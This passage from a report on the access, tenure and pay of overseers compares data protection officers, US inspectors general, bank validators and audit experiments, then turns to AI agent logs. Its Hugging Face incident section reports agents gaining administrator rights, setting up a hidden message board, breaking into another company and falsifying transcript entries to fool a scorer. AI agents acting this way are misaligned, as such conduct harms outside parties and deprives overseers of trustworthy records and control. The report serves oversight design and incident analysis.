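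About 70% of the organisations used AI or planned to. In this group, 58% of officers said they were always or often involved in AI projects, and 42% said they rarely or never were. One in five didn't know what types of personal data the systems used for training or operation. Poor documentation is part of the problem. Organisations buy 73% of their AI systems from outside suppliers, and 44% of officers complained that the documentation was unclear or missing. The invented hospital officer had a similar problem, because the vendor held the logs.

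The CNIL also sorted the officers into three statistical profiles, and the best-resourced had the most involvement in AI:

| Profile | Share of officers | Have a budget | Have a team | Involved in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional | 32% | 4% | 11% | 43% |
| Part of a wider job | 52% | 35% | 21% | 58% |
| Full profession | 16% | 93% | 53% | 72% |

Better funding may increase involvement, because an officer with time to attend project meetings is more likely to be invited. But organisation size may also explain the difference, since 69% of the professionals worked in organisations with at least 1,000 employees, compared with 8% of the occasional officers, and large organisations may run more formal projects. Even in the best-resourced group, more than a quarter were not regularly involved.

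Of the organisations using or planning AI, 80% had no AI ethics committee or similar group. In organisations that had an AI strategy or were writing one, officers most often named the IT department among those supervising AI projects (44%), followed by themselves (39%). The IT department may be supervising systems that it chose.

Surveys of AI governance staff are less informative about power. The *AI Governance Profession Report*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, draws on a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries in spring 2024. Treasury & Risk (2025) reports that 77% said their organisation was working on AI governance, while 49% mentioned a lack of understanding of the legal obligations. Working on AI governance can mean anything from drafting a policy to blocking a product, so the 77% is better evidence that organisations are doing governance work than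 that their governance staff have authority.

The budgets of privacy teams, which many companies expect to take on AI work, may also be under pressure. In a 2026 survey by ISACA, an association for technology professionals, 43% of more than 1,800 privacy specialists called their privacy budget underfunded. ISACA also found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year, though the actual fall could be smaller because different people may have answered each year.

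### Inspectors general and the right to "all records"

US inspectors general have a much stronger right to information than data protection officers do. They audit federal agencies and investigate fraud and misconduct inside them. Legis1, summarising a report by the Congressional Research Service, counts 70 such offices created by statute and says they report directly to Congress. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gave them access to "all records" available to the agency they oversee.

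In July 2015 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the phrase "all records" did not fully override other laws that restrict the disclosure of grand jury testimony, wiretaps and consumer credit information. The department's inspector general could still get such material for most, but not all, of his work. He needed the department to agree that an investigation qualified, so he could no longer get it without the consent of those he oversaw.

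The department had a serious argument, because grand jury secrecy protects witnesses and people who may never be charged. The problem was that the department's own lawyers decided what its inspector general could see.

In December 2016, after 17 months, Congress settled the dispute over two words in a statute that had seemed clear for decades. Under the Inspector General Empowerment Act, inspectors general may see all records regardless of other laws, unless Congress has expressly limited access for inspectors general specifically. They must also tell Congress if an agency restricts or significantly delays their access, or tries to use their budget to weaken them. This gives them a regular occasion to make such obstacles public.

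### Seventeen dismissals

On 24 January 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including all but two of those at cabinet departments. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. A president may dismiss an inspector general but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive, case-specific reason, and Trump gave neither.

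Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that the dismissals had violated the Inspector General Act but declined to order the government to reinstate them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025), they had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not put right. The judge did not consider the loss of 30 days of work irreparable. PYMNTS reports that even if she had reinstated them, the president could have lawfully dismissed them again after giving proper notice.

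The judge postponed a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled on the dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Government Executive (2025). She also left open whether the Constitution allows Congress to restrict such dismissals. Greenblatt (2025), a former Interior Department inspector general and former chair of the inspectors general's council, stressed in *District Court Ruling on Dismissal of IGs* that the court had found a violation of the law.

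Congress may have little room to give inspectors general more protection from dismissal. In December 2025 a federal appeals court upheld Trump's dismissal of members of two other agencies, whom the law allowed to be fired only for cause. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025), the court held that these officials exercised the kind of executive power that makes such protection invalid. The case did not concern inspectors general, who mostly audit and investigate.

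The 2016 Act did not protect the inspectors general who were dismissed, because the right to see records belongs to the office rather than to the person who holds it. The day after the emails, all 17 offices still had the same legal access to their agencies' files. The dismissals changed who would decide which files to request, and what that person knew about the risks of the job. A cautious successor could leave the worst files unopened without anyone breaking the rules on access. By contrast, the Ombudsman in the Robodebt case had a secure position but incomplete records.

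There is a case for letting an elected president remove a watchdog who is lazy, biased or incompetent. Requiring notice and a reason allows this while giving Congress a month to object. But the requirement is weak if a court can find a violation and nobody gets their job back, because the next president then has little to fear from skipping the notice.

### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use statistical models to decide such things as who gets a loan and how much capital to hold against losses. Model validators, who may be employees or outside experts, check whether the models work. Their work is more like an AI safety team's than an inspector general's is, because they do much of it before the bank starts using a model.

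In 2011 US bank supervisors adopted the principle of "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve defined this as critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can identify a model's limitations and bring about appropriate changes. It depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". A validator whose bonus depends on a quick launch lacks the right incentives, and one who can't follow the mathematics lacks competence. A validator has influence if the developers expect to change the model when she objects, which is harder to write into a job description.

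On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance keeps effective challenge but describes it slightly differently. The people who perform it need appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change".

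However, supervisors won't criticize a bank just for not following the guidance. This reflects the agencies' general rules on guidance, and supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads to violations of law or unsafe practices. A validator who asks for more staff can point to good practice, but she can't warn her managers that they are breaking a requirement. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the regulators also rescinded the model risk booklet in the handbook for bank examiners.

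The new text gives banks more freedom in two ways that matter for access. First, it treats the quality of validation as dependent on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk management. This is reasonable, because a separate department can still do poor work, but an outsider can check whether validators report to the developers' manager much more easily than she can judge the rigour of their reviews. Second, the guidance expects validation before a model's first use but allows exceptions for circumstances such as "an urgent business need". The bank should then consider controls such as limits on the model's use or closer monitoring. Urgent needs might arise often, since a company can create one by announcing a launch date before testing the model.

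It is hard to establish whether validators had real influence under either version, because US bank examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential. The regulators cite 15 years of supervisory experience as a reason for the revision, but the guidance gives no figures on how often examiners found that a bank had ignored its validators. Effective challenge is therefore better supported as a description of what an overseer needs than as a way to provide it.

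The new guidance covers simpler AI models but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must work out their own controls for these systems, so a bank's validator currently has less official guidance to cite about an agent that handles customers' complaints than about a credit score. The agencies plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

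### What carries over to AI overseers

The experience of data protection officers suggests that a general duty to provide resources is weak, and the promises of resources in the EU's AI Act and the general-purpose AI Code of Practice are just as vague. If two-thirds of French data protection officers have no budget under a similar duty, AI overseers should expect the same unless somebody specifies in writing a sum, a number of staff or a right to decide what is enough. Frontier developers have far more money than a typical French employer, so they would have less excuse for not providing a budget.

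Anyone who surveys AI overseers should ask for facts that another person could check, such as how many staff work only for the overseer, how many requests for records the company refused, and how many days before a launch the overseer received the documents. Overseers and executives at the same companies should answer separately so that their answers can be compared. The survey would be small because there are few frontier developers, but a regulator could follow up on every reply.

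Access and tenure need separate protection. A company could adopt the fixed terms and limits on removal that Yoshino and Lemos propose without the constitutional doubts that such protection raises for US officials. It could also require notice before a dismissal takes effect and let the overseer publish during the notice period. These rules should include a remedy, such as automatic reinstatement until an arbitrator has ruled, because a notice requirement does little to protect an overseer if the only penalty for breaking it is a ruling eight months later.

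Some AI overseers already have more power over deployment than the older offices do. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, while neither a data protection officer nor an inspector general can halt a project. An AI company could therefore give its overseers the same access to records as the older offices and also let them veto a release.

The older offices' outside support is much harder to copy. Data protection authorities can fine the employers of data protection officers, and examiners visit the institutions where bank validators work. Inspectors general could ask Congress to restore their access when the Justice Department narrowed it, though Congress did not reinstate inspectors general who lost their jobs. A company's safety committee usually has no comparable outside support. The California Attorney General can enforce OpenAI's agreement but can't add rights that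 the agreement leaves out. A legislature could add those rights for every developer at once, but it would probably first have to require developers to have a safety committee, which neither SB 53 nor the AI Act does.

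## Experiments on overseers and auditors

The French survey of data protection officers couldn't separate the effect of a budget from the effect of an organisation's size. An experiment can separate such causes because researchers choose at random who gets more information, has the right to decide or is paid by a different party. Any later differences between the groups then come from that change or from chance. However, the setting is usually artificial, since few companies would let a researcher weaken half of their safety committees.

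### The right to decide, in a laboratory

In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Fehr, Herz and Wilkening turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a computer game for 504 volunteers, mostly students in Zurich. Each principal played with an agent, and both saw 36 cards. One card lay face up and gave each of them 10 points. Among the face-down cards, one gave the principal 40 points, another gave the agent 40, and the other 33 gave nothing. Each player also got 20 or 35 points from the other's 40-point card, depending on the version of the game.

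The principal started with the right to choose the card and could hand that right to the agent. Both players then privately bought a chance of seeing all the cards. A 5% chance cost 0.06 points and certainty cost 25. The player without the right recommended a card, and the other player then chose. In the main versions, participants played ten rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner. The principal again stands for the overseer and the agent for the administrators.

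Principals who had the right to decide but had not seen the cards followed the agent's recommendation 94.1% of the time. Those who had seen the cards always chose their own favourite. As the model predicts, the right to decide gave principals control of the outcome only when they had also seen the cards.

However, following the agent's recommendation was sensible in this game. The agent's favourite card gave the principal at least twice as many points as the safe card, and agents who knew nothing almost always recommended the safe one. No card took points away from the principal, so the experiment doesn't show whether an uninformed overseer would also approve a proposal that could do serious damage.

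The players' search effort differed from the model's predictions. Each player bought a percentage chance of seeing the cards, and the table lists that chance as effort for cases where the principal kept the right to choose.

| Principal's points from agent's favourite | Agent's points from principal's favourite | Principal's effort: predicted / actual | Agent's effort: predicted / actual | Agents' choices of zero effort | Principals who gave up the right: predicted / actual |
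|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 55 / 55.7 | 25 / 22.8 | 39% | 0% / 16.3% |
| 20 | 20 | 55 / 66.1 | 25 / 14.3 | 49% | 0% / 13.9% |
| 35 | 35 | 45 / 48.2 | 35 / 26.5 | 29% | 100% / 35.5% |
| 35 | 20 | 45 / 58.2 | 35 / 17.3 | 50% | 100% / 42.7% |

Principals searched at least as hard as predicted, and in two versions much harder. Agents searched less than predicted, and many made no effort, although a small search cost almost nothing. In the last version, the model predicts that the agent's choice will prevail about 19% of the time, but the players' average efforts imply a rate of only about 7%.

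Fehr and colleagues think the agents wanted to avoid regret, because an agent who finds the best card and is then overruled feels worse than one who never looked. Players who turned down more small gambles, which the researchers took as a sign of regret aversion, were also more likely to make no effort. Resentment doesn't seem to explain the lack of effort, since agents searched about as much as before when a computer randomly assigned the right to decide and they had nobody to blame.

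These results are encouraging for overseers whose approval is required. A committee with that power may study the evidence harder than the theory suggests, provided it can get the evidence at a reasonable cost. In the game, information cost both players the same. Fehr and colleagues did not test what happens when it costs one side much more, as it usually does for an AI overseer.

An overseer who can only advise is in the agent's position. If executives regularly overrule her, she may stop looking for problems, even with full access to the logs. Outsiders could not tell from her silence whether she had stopped looking or had found nothing wrong. Still, the behavior of students who played for about an hour and earned around $35 is weak evidence of how professionals with a legal duty and a reputation to protect would behave.

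The last column of the table concerns the people who hold power, the principals. In two versions of the game, most principals kept the right even though they could expect to earn more by giving it away. Those who gave it up earned 30% more in one version and 45% more in the other. Practice helped only somewhat, as principals in a longer game with stronger incentives gave up the right 56.5% of the time in the second half of 50 rounds.

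The principals seem to have disliked being overruled. In one version of the game, the player without the right to decide could neither search nor recommend a card, so a principal who gave up that right could not be overruled. Principals gave it up 67.1% of the time in that version, but only 41.3% of the time in a version where they could be overruled, even though giving it up paid even more there. AI executives might similarly resist giving a committee the power to block releases, even if the company would gain from being more trusted. The comparison is loose, because a principal in the game gave up the whole decision, while an executive who accepts a veto keeps most of it.

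### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify those who filed false reports. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

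Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. They took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly selected about half for a new system in 2009 and 2010. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
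- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. The auditors put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where only 19% of the repeat readings fell. Much lower readings would presumably have looked more suspicious.

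Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading when they worked under the new system, so the result can't be due to more honest firms joining the scheme. The firms evidently knew how to do an accurate audit, and they could enter the factories and take samples under either system, but under the old one they lacked a good reason to report what they found.

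### Did the factories become cleaner?

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary. The improvement was mainly in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The estimated effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

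A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the overall effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues believe the extreme readings are genuine because those factories had a record of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which fits the regulator's habit of reserving its harshest penalties for them. More honest reports could change factories' behaviour because the regulator acted on them. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the water or electricity of about 10% of the factories.

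The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomize it separately. They also argue that some of the changes would not work alone. For instance, paying auditors from a central pool helps little if the factory can still choose a lenient one, and assigning auditors at random is not enough if the fee doesn't cover the cost of a proper audit.

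### What Gujarat suggests for AI assessors

An assessor chosen and paid by a developer has the same conflict of interest that Gujarat's auditors had before the reform. METR takes no fee from the company but still needs its invitation. Gujarat's reform dealt with both problems, since factories could not turn the auditors away.

The common fund that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would therefore include only one of the four changes. The other three would require someone other than the developers to assign the assessors, and another team to repeat some of the assessors' tests and reward accurate work.

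Parts of the reform would be hard to transfer to AI. Pollutants have legal limits and standard measurement methods, so two engineers who sample the same pipe should get similar numbers. Assessors have no such standard for whether a model deceives its users. A second team could rerun a test on the same checkpoint but might reasonably disagree about what the result means. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Far fewer organisations could assess a frontier model, and random assignment does little if only two have the necessary skills.

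Gujarat's auditors reported false numbers, a much cruder problem than an assessor softening a sentence to keep a client. Repeat measurements can expose false numbers, but they would help less with a report whose numbers are all correct but which leaves out the most worrying question.

Duflo and colleagues mention a proposal by the economist Rahman (2012) that whoever employs an inspector should secretly change something and see whether the inspector reports it. This could suit AI better than factories, because the test would not require anyone to cause real pollution. A public authority could have a fault hidden in a copy of a model and give that copy to an assessor among several ordinary models. However, the test would mainly measure whether assessors find the kinds of fault its designers thought of, and an assessor who suspected a test might report the fault just to pass.

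### Professionals overseeing a biased AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied people who supervise individual AI recommendations. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people act as applicants for jobs or loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality, while the "generic" AI used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

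In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy each chose between two applicants 12 times. The researchers randomly assigned 460 to work without AI, 474 to work with the fair AI and 477 to work with the generic one. They told the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate. They also showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade and left the final choice to the professional. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, these overseers had causal power and a fair amount of epistemic access.

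The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

This weak influence still changed the overall pattern. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. The overseers did not correct the system's bias, although they knew about it and could reject any recommendation.

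The payment scheme may help explain this. The professionals earned more if their chosen applicant performed well, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. A company that rewards its overseers for results similarly tempts them to tolerate an unfair system that predicts well. The researchers did not vary the payment scheme, so they can't say how much it mattered.

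The AI did not decide alone in any of the groups. The professionals often ignored the generic AI, so they may well have discriminated less than it would have alone. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, and the results support this. The Lab also suggests that oversight may perpetuate discrimination, but this is harder to judge without a comparison with the AI alone.

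### The employer's norms

The study's evidence about employers comes from interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, who volunteered after the experiment. They distinguished their own biases from those of their organisation and of society. They saw representing their employer's perspective as their job and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When their own idea of fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first.

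Better access might make little difference to this kind of overseer. A hiring manager who thinks her employer wants the fastest shortlist might see the AI's bias clearly and still not think it is her place to act on it. The volunteers also wanted more guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they seldom learned how their decisions had turned out. An employer could provide the guidance and the feedback without changing the AI.

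This is much weaker evidence than the main experiment. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common the attitude is, and Gaudeul and colleagues did not randomly assign participants different employer instructions. A follow-up could tell half the professionals that their company reviews decisions for discrimination and the other half that it reviews them for speed. This would show whether the norm changes decisions or only gives people a respectable explanation for them.

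### Does explaining the system help?

Walter (2023) cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues (2022) in which participants could not identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports, possibly from the same experiment, that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of using it.

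An explanation of how a system usually works may not help a person recognise that a particular answer is wrong, and seeing the AI's answer can make people's decisions worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people received a model's score before making a decision. Their decisions did not become more accurate, and in some conditions racial disparities widened because people stayed close to the score. It also mentions dermatologists who became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer.

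But oversight sometimes works well. The Parliament Magazine cites child welfare experts in the UK who corrected bad advice from an algorithm, and drivers who took over when their autonomous cars got into danger. A likely reason is that they had their own information. A driver can see the road and a child welfare worker may know the family, whereas a participant in an online experiment often knows little beyond what appears on the screen. If that explains the difference, an overseer at an AI company needs her own copy of the logs more than a better explanation of the company's conclusions.

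*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a matter of organisational design before interface design. It recommends training overseers on cases where the AI is known to be wrong, and making sure that employees' careers don't suffer when their overrides slow the work down. It also recommends reviewing employees' agreements with the AI as well as their disagreements, because if an employer reviews only the disagreements, employees can easily avoid scrutiny by agreeing.

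### Access and the will to use it

The experiments support a distinction between getting information and acting on it. In the card game, people with the right to decide usually followed others when they lacked information. The game's design partly explains this result, because a principal who had seen no cards had little other basis for a decision. The evidence that access to information isn't enough is stronger. Gujarat's auditors misreported pollution that they could measure, and the professionals in the Commission's study discriminated even after a warning.

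A company that gives its overseer the logs should therefore also consider who pays her, who can replace her, and whether anyone checks her work. Outsiders should ask the same questions before treating her approval as proof that a system is safe. Changing who pays her won't solve every case, because the professionals who put their company's interests first may have done so out of loyalty, which a central fund can't do much to change.

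None of these experiments tested a board or a safety committee at a frontier developer. A committee makes a few large decisions as a group, with lawyers and executives in the room, so it may behave differently from one person who makes 12 quick choices. More recent work by Gaube and colleagues and by Faas and colleagues offers a framework and design workshops. These are useful for planning oversight, but they don't measure the effect of giving overseers more information or authority.

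Researchers could use mock release reviews to test whether access to logs and the power to block a release affect oversight. They could recruit 60 panels of experienced reviewers and give each the same invented release file, with a reassuring summary that the test logs contradict. Half of the panels would also get the logs. Within each half, some panels could block the release and the rest could only advise. If the panels with logs usually found the contradiction but approved the release anyway, better access alone would not have helped. In a second round, a fictional chief executive could decide which panels return for more paid work. The panels would know that the release was invented, so the experiment would probably understate the pressure that a real launch date puts on a committee.

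## Logs: what is recorded, who can alter it, and who can read it

An AI agent may take thousands of steps on a single task, so a log of only its questions and answers would leave out most of what it did. The table lists what an overseer needs from an agent's log, with invented examples from a software test.

| Part of the log | Example | What an overseer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | "Find the flaw in this program" | What someone asked the agent to do |
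| Outputs | "I found the flaw" | What the agent claimed |
| Tool calls (instructions to other programs) and results | The agent requests a file and a server refuses | What the agent did |
| Reasoning text | "The file may be available elsewhere" | Why it may have done it |
| Permissions | The agent may install software but not browse the web | Whether it exceeded its limits |
| Configuration changes | An engineer switches off a monitor at 14:05 | Which safeguards were running |
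| Approvals | The duty officer allows the test to resume | Who knew of a problem and what they decided |

Each entry also needs an exact time and the model version. Approvals are the easiest part to lose, because people often give them in a chat message or phone call. Reasoning text may be becoming a less dependable record, as Tomek Korbak warned.

The engineers who run the servers normally have administrator rights over the log too. They decide what the system records, how long it keeps the entries and who can read them, and they can usually delete entries. They need these powers to fix faults and free up storage, but an engineer, or an intruder with an engineer's password, can also use them to remove evidence.

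### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented test of an AI developer's logs is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents first wrote a file to the internal server that supplied their software packages on 20 April. On 12 May, an agent in training left a message on the server asking others for a missing file. On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the server. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent's use of the server as a message board and the forbidden internet access.

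On 26 June agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, gained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders had already recognised from the logs that the agents were using the server as a message board, but they let the test continue. After the server failed on 4 July, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and took the server offline. Yet, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

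The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents set up a new message board the next day. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July, when the two companies compared records. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the passwords and keys that OpenAI found among the agents' files, and its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's server. Either company would have taken longer to establish the link from its own logs alone.

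### Monitors that were not running

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure what the models could do. The tests also ran without a safeguard in which a second model reviews risky actions. OpenAI monitored agents' reasoning text mainly when staff used agents to write code, not in research tests like these.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring when it already knew what to look for. An earlier alert might also have changed little, since the 27 June alert reached responders and the test continued.

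OpenAI's new rules address that second problem. The most severe alerts now go to staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds. These changes make pausing the default instead of continuing, much as the "no evidence, no release" rule changes the default for a launch.

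### What the outside investigators received

Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they requested data and OpenAI supplied it in stages.

The researchers started with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and soon had about 285. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers then took random messages from the message board and tried to find the agents that had written them. This check and a larger one by OpenAI showed that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. In mid-August OpenAI raised coverage to over 90% by supplying nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

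The larger set gave the researchers more detail and a new finding, that agents had succeeded in falsifying some entries in their own transcripts. There is no sign that OpenAI chose the first set to mislead them, and it invited them back twice. But even an honest selection can omit important evidence if the people under review don't yet understand what happened.

The transcripts gave no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available, so the researchers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. OpenAI retrieved 20 exact times so they could check this method. The researchers also couldn't run the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had blocked its own researchers from using that model too.

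OpenAI told the researchers that replacing the compromised server on 6 July had erased every message on the first board. But OpenAI's technical report says the company preserved the old server's storage, and the report dates the board's first message to the minute, so some of the record evidently survived. The researchers received only one transcript from before the replacement. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps, but they could not check this. The replacement was an ordinary repair to close a security hole, which shows that a company can lose evidence without intending to.

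The two reports also differ on whether agents managed to alter the logs. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The agents wrote these to deceive an automated scorer, on the mistaken assumption that it would read the transcripts. All the false entries the researchers found were small experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI meant different runs or a different copy of the logs.

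The message board's record has a similar weakness. Agents again had administrator rights over the server on 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board for the investigation. The researchers think it unlikely that agents changed the messages, but they can't rule it out.

### How long it takes to read the record

The board held about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus some items that the researchers could not classify. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take nearly 600 hours, not counting the transcripts. Three people working 12-hour days for six days would have only 216 hours between them.

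Reading the transcripts is a much larger task, because many run to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). If they average one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each transcript. All 1,300 would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

This is why Wijk and colleagues handed so much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it misled them. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of processing, which OpenAI provided free. The researchers also needed OpenAI to raise their usage limits and remove a filter that had interfered with their work.

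An overseer with a legal right to every transcript but no such allowance could have read only a small sample. She could run an open model on her own machines instead of relying on the developer's, but she would need processors to run it and people to check its work. Looking for causes takes even longer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including of how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

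### Horizon: records by request

The British Post Office had a different problem because another company, Fujitsu, held its records. Fujitsu ran Horizon, the accounting system whose figures the Post Office used to prosecute or sue postmasters (its branch managers) when money appeared to be missing.

*Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* (Patterson, 2023) cites a contractual requirement for an audit trail secure enough "that it cannot be altered or deleted". But to see older records, the Post Office had to ask Fujitsu for an extract through an "audit record query".

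Post Office's *Process of making ARQ request to Fujitsu* (2024), a letter from its lawyers to the public inquiry, confirms that the Post Office could make 720 ARQ requests to Fujitsu a year within the basic price of the contract. The Post Office typically exceeded this allowance, and each extra request cost £225, though Fujitsu had refunded some of the extra charges and waived others connected with claims by postmasters. Fujitsu usually took two to six weeks to reply. The Post Office could see the most recent 12 months of data itself.

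Titles of emails published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry show that limits existed earlier too. They mention a threshold of 100 queries for banking data and a chargeable contract change to raise it. The Post Office's own staff didn't always know the terms. In *Audit Record Requests (Increase In Limits)*, Simpson (June 2008) asked a colleague to help find the contract that covered such queries, because he did not know its reference.

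These documents confirm that the contract rationed access, but they don't show that the limit harmed any particular prosecution. The figure of 720 applies to October 2024, years after the prosecutions, and the letter does not discuss them.

Even when the Post Office requested data, the quality of the extracts was a problem. In 2005 it asked for data on the branch of Lee Castleton, a postmaster it was suing, and Fujitsu sent a spreadsheet of selected fields. The Independent's *Fujitsu staff feared mistakes being made as Post Office used ‘manipulated’ data* reports a Fujitsu engineer's evidence that his own team received such data in raw form, while some extracts he had seen appeared filtered. Patterson, a Fujitsu director, wrote that the company could not confirm that the extracts alone would have let a postmaster tell whether Horizon was working correctly.

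A postmaster who lacked independent records could hardly challenge an extract. In one appeal, Fujitsu's data did not show transactions that went missing in 2008 and that its staff later reinserted remotely. The Independent reports that a Fujitsu witness thought it "highly likely" that nobody would have discovered the inaccuracy if the postmaster had not produced a report on giro cheques in court.

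### How a tamper-evident log works

A contract can forbid people to alter a log, but the log's readers also need a way to detect changes. A tamper-evident log provides this in three steps.

1. The system calculates a hash for each entry. A hash is a short code that a fixed mathematical rule produces from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, while changing one comma gives a completely different one.
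2. The system links the hashes in a chain by including the previous hash in each calculation. Every hash then depends on all the entries before it.
3. The system regularly sends the latest hash to an outsider whom the administrator doesn't control, such as a regulator or an auditor.

Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a simpler rule. Each entry has a number that represents its text. Multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the entry's number and keeping the last three digits gives the next hash. The chain starts from 0.

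| Entry | Original number | Original hash | Number after alteration | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent starts the test | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2. Engineer switches off the monitor | 345 | 185 | 612 | 452 |
| 3. Agent contacts an outside server | 210 | 505 | 210 | 374 |
| 4. Engineer switches on the monitor | 418 | 953 | 418 | 036 |

The second hash, for example, is 7 × 120 + 345 = 1,185, shortened to its last three digits, 185. After the fourth entry, the system sends 953 to an outside auditor.

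An administrator changes entry two to "Engineer checks the monitor", which has the number 612. If she does nothing else, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 452 where the log still shows 185. But she controls the log, so she recalculates that hash and every later one, and the log looks consistent again. Its final hash is now 036, while the auditor holds 953, so he knows that somebody has altered the log, though not which entry. If he had received a hash after every entry, he could trace the first difference to entry two.

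An administrator could defeat this toy rule by adjusting a later entry until the total matched. Common hash functions, such as SHA-256, prevent this because nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

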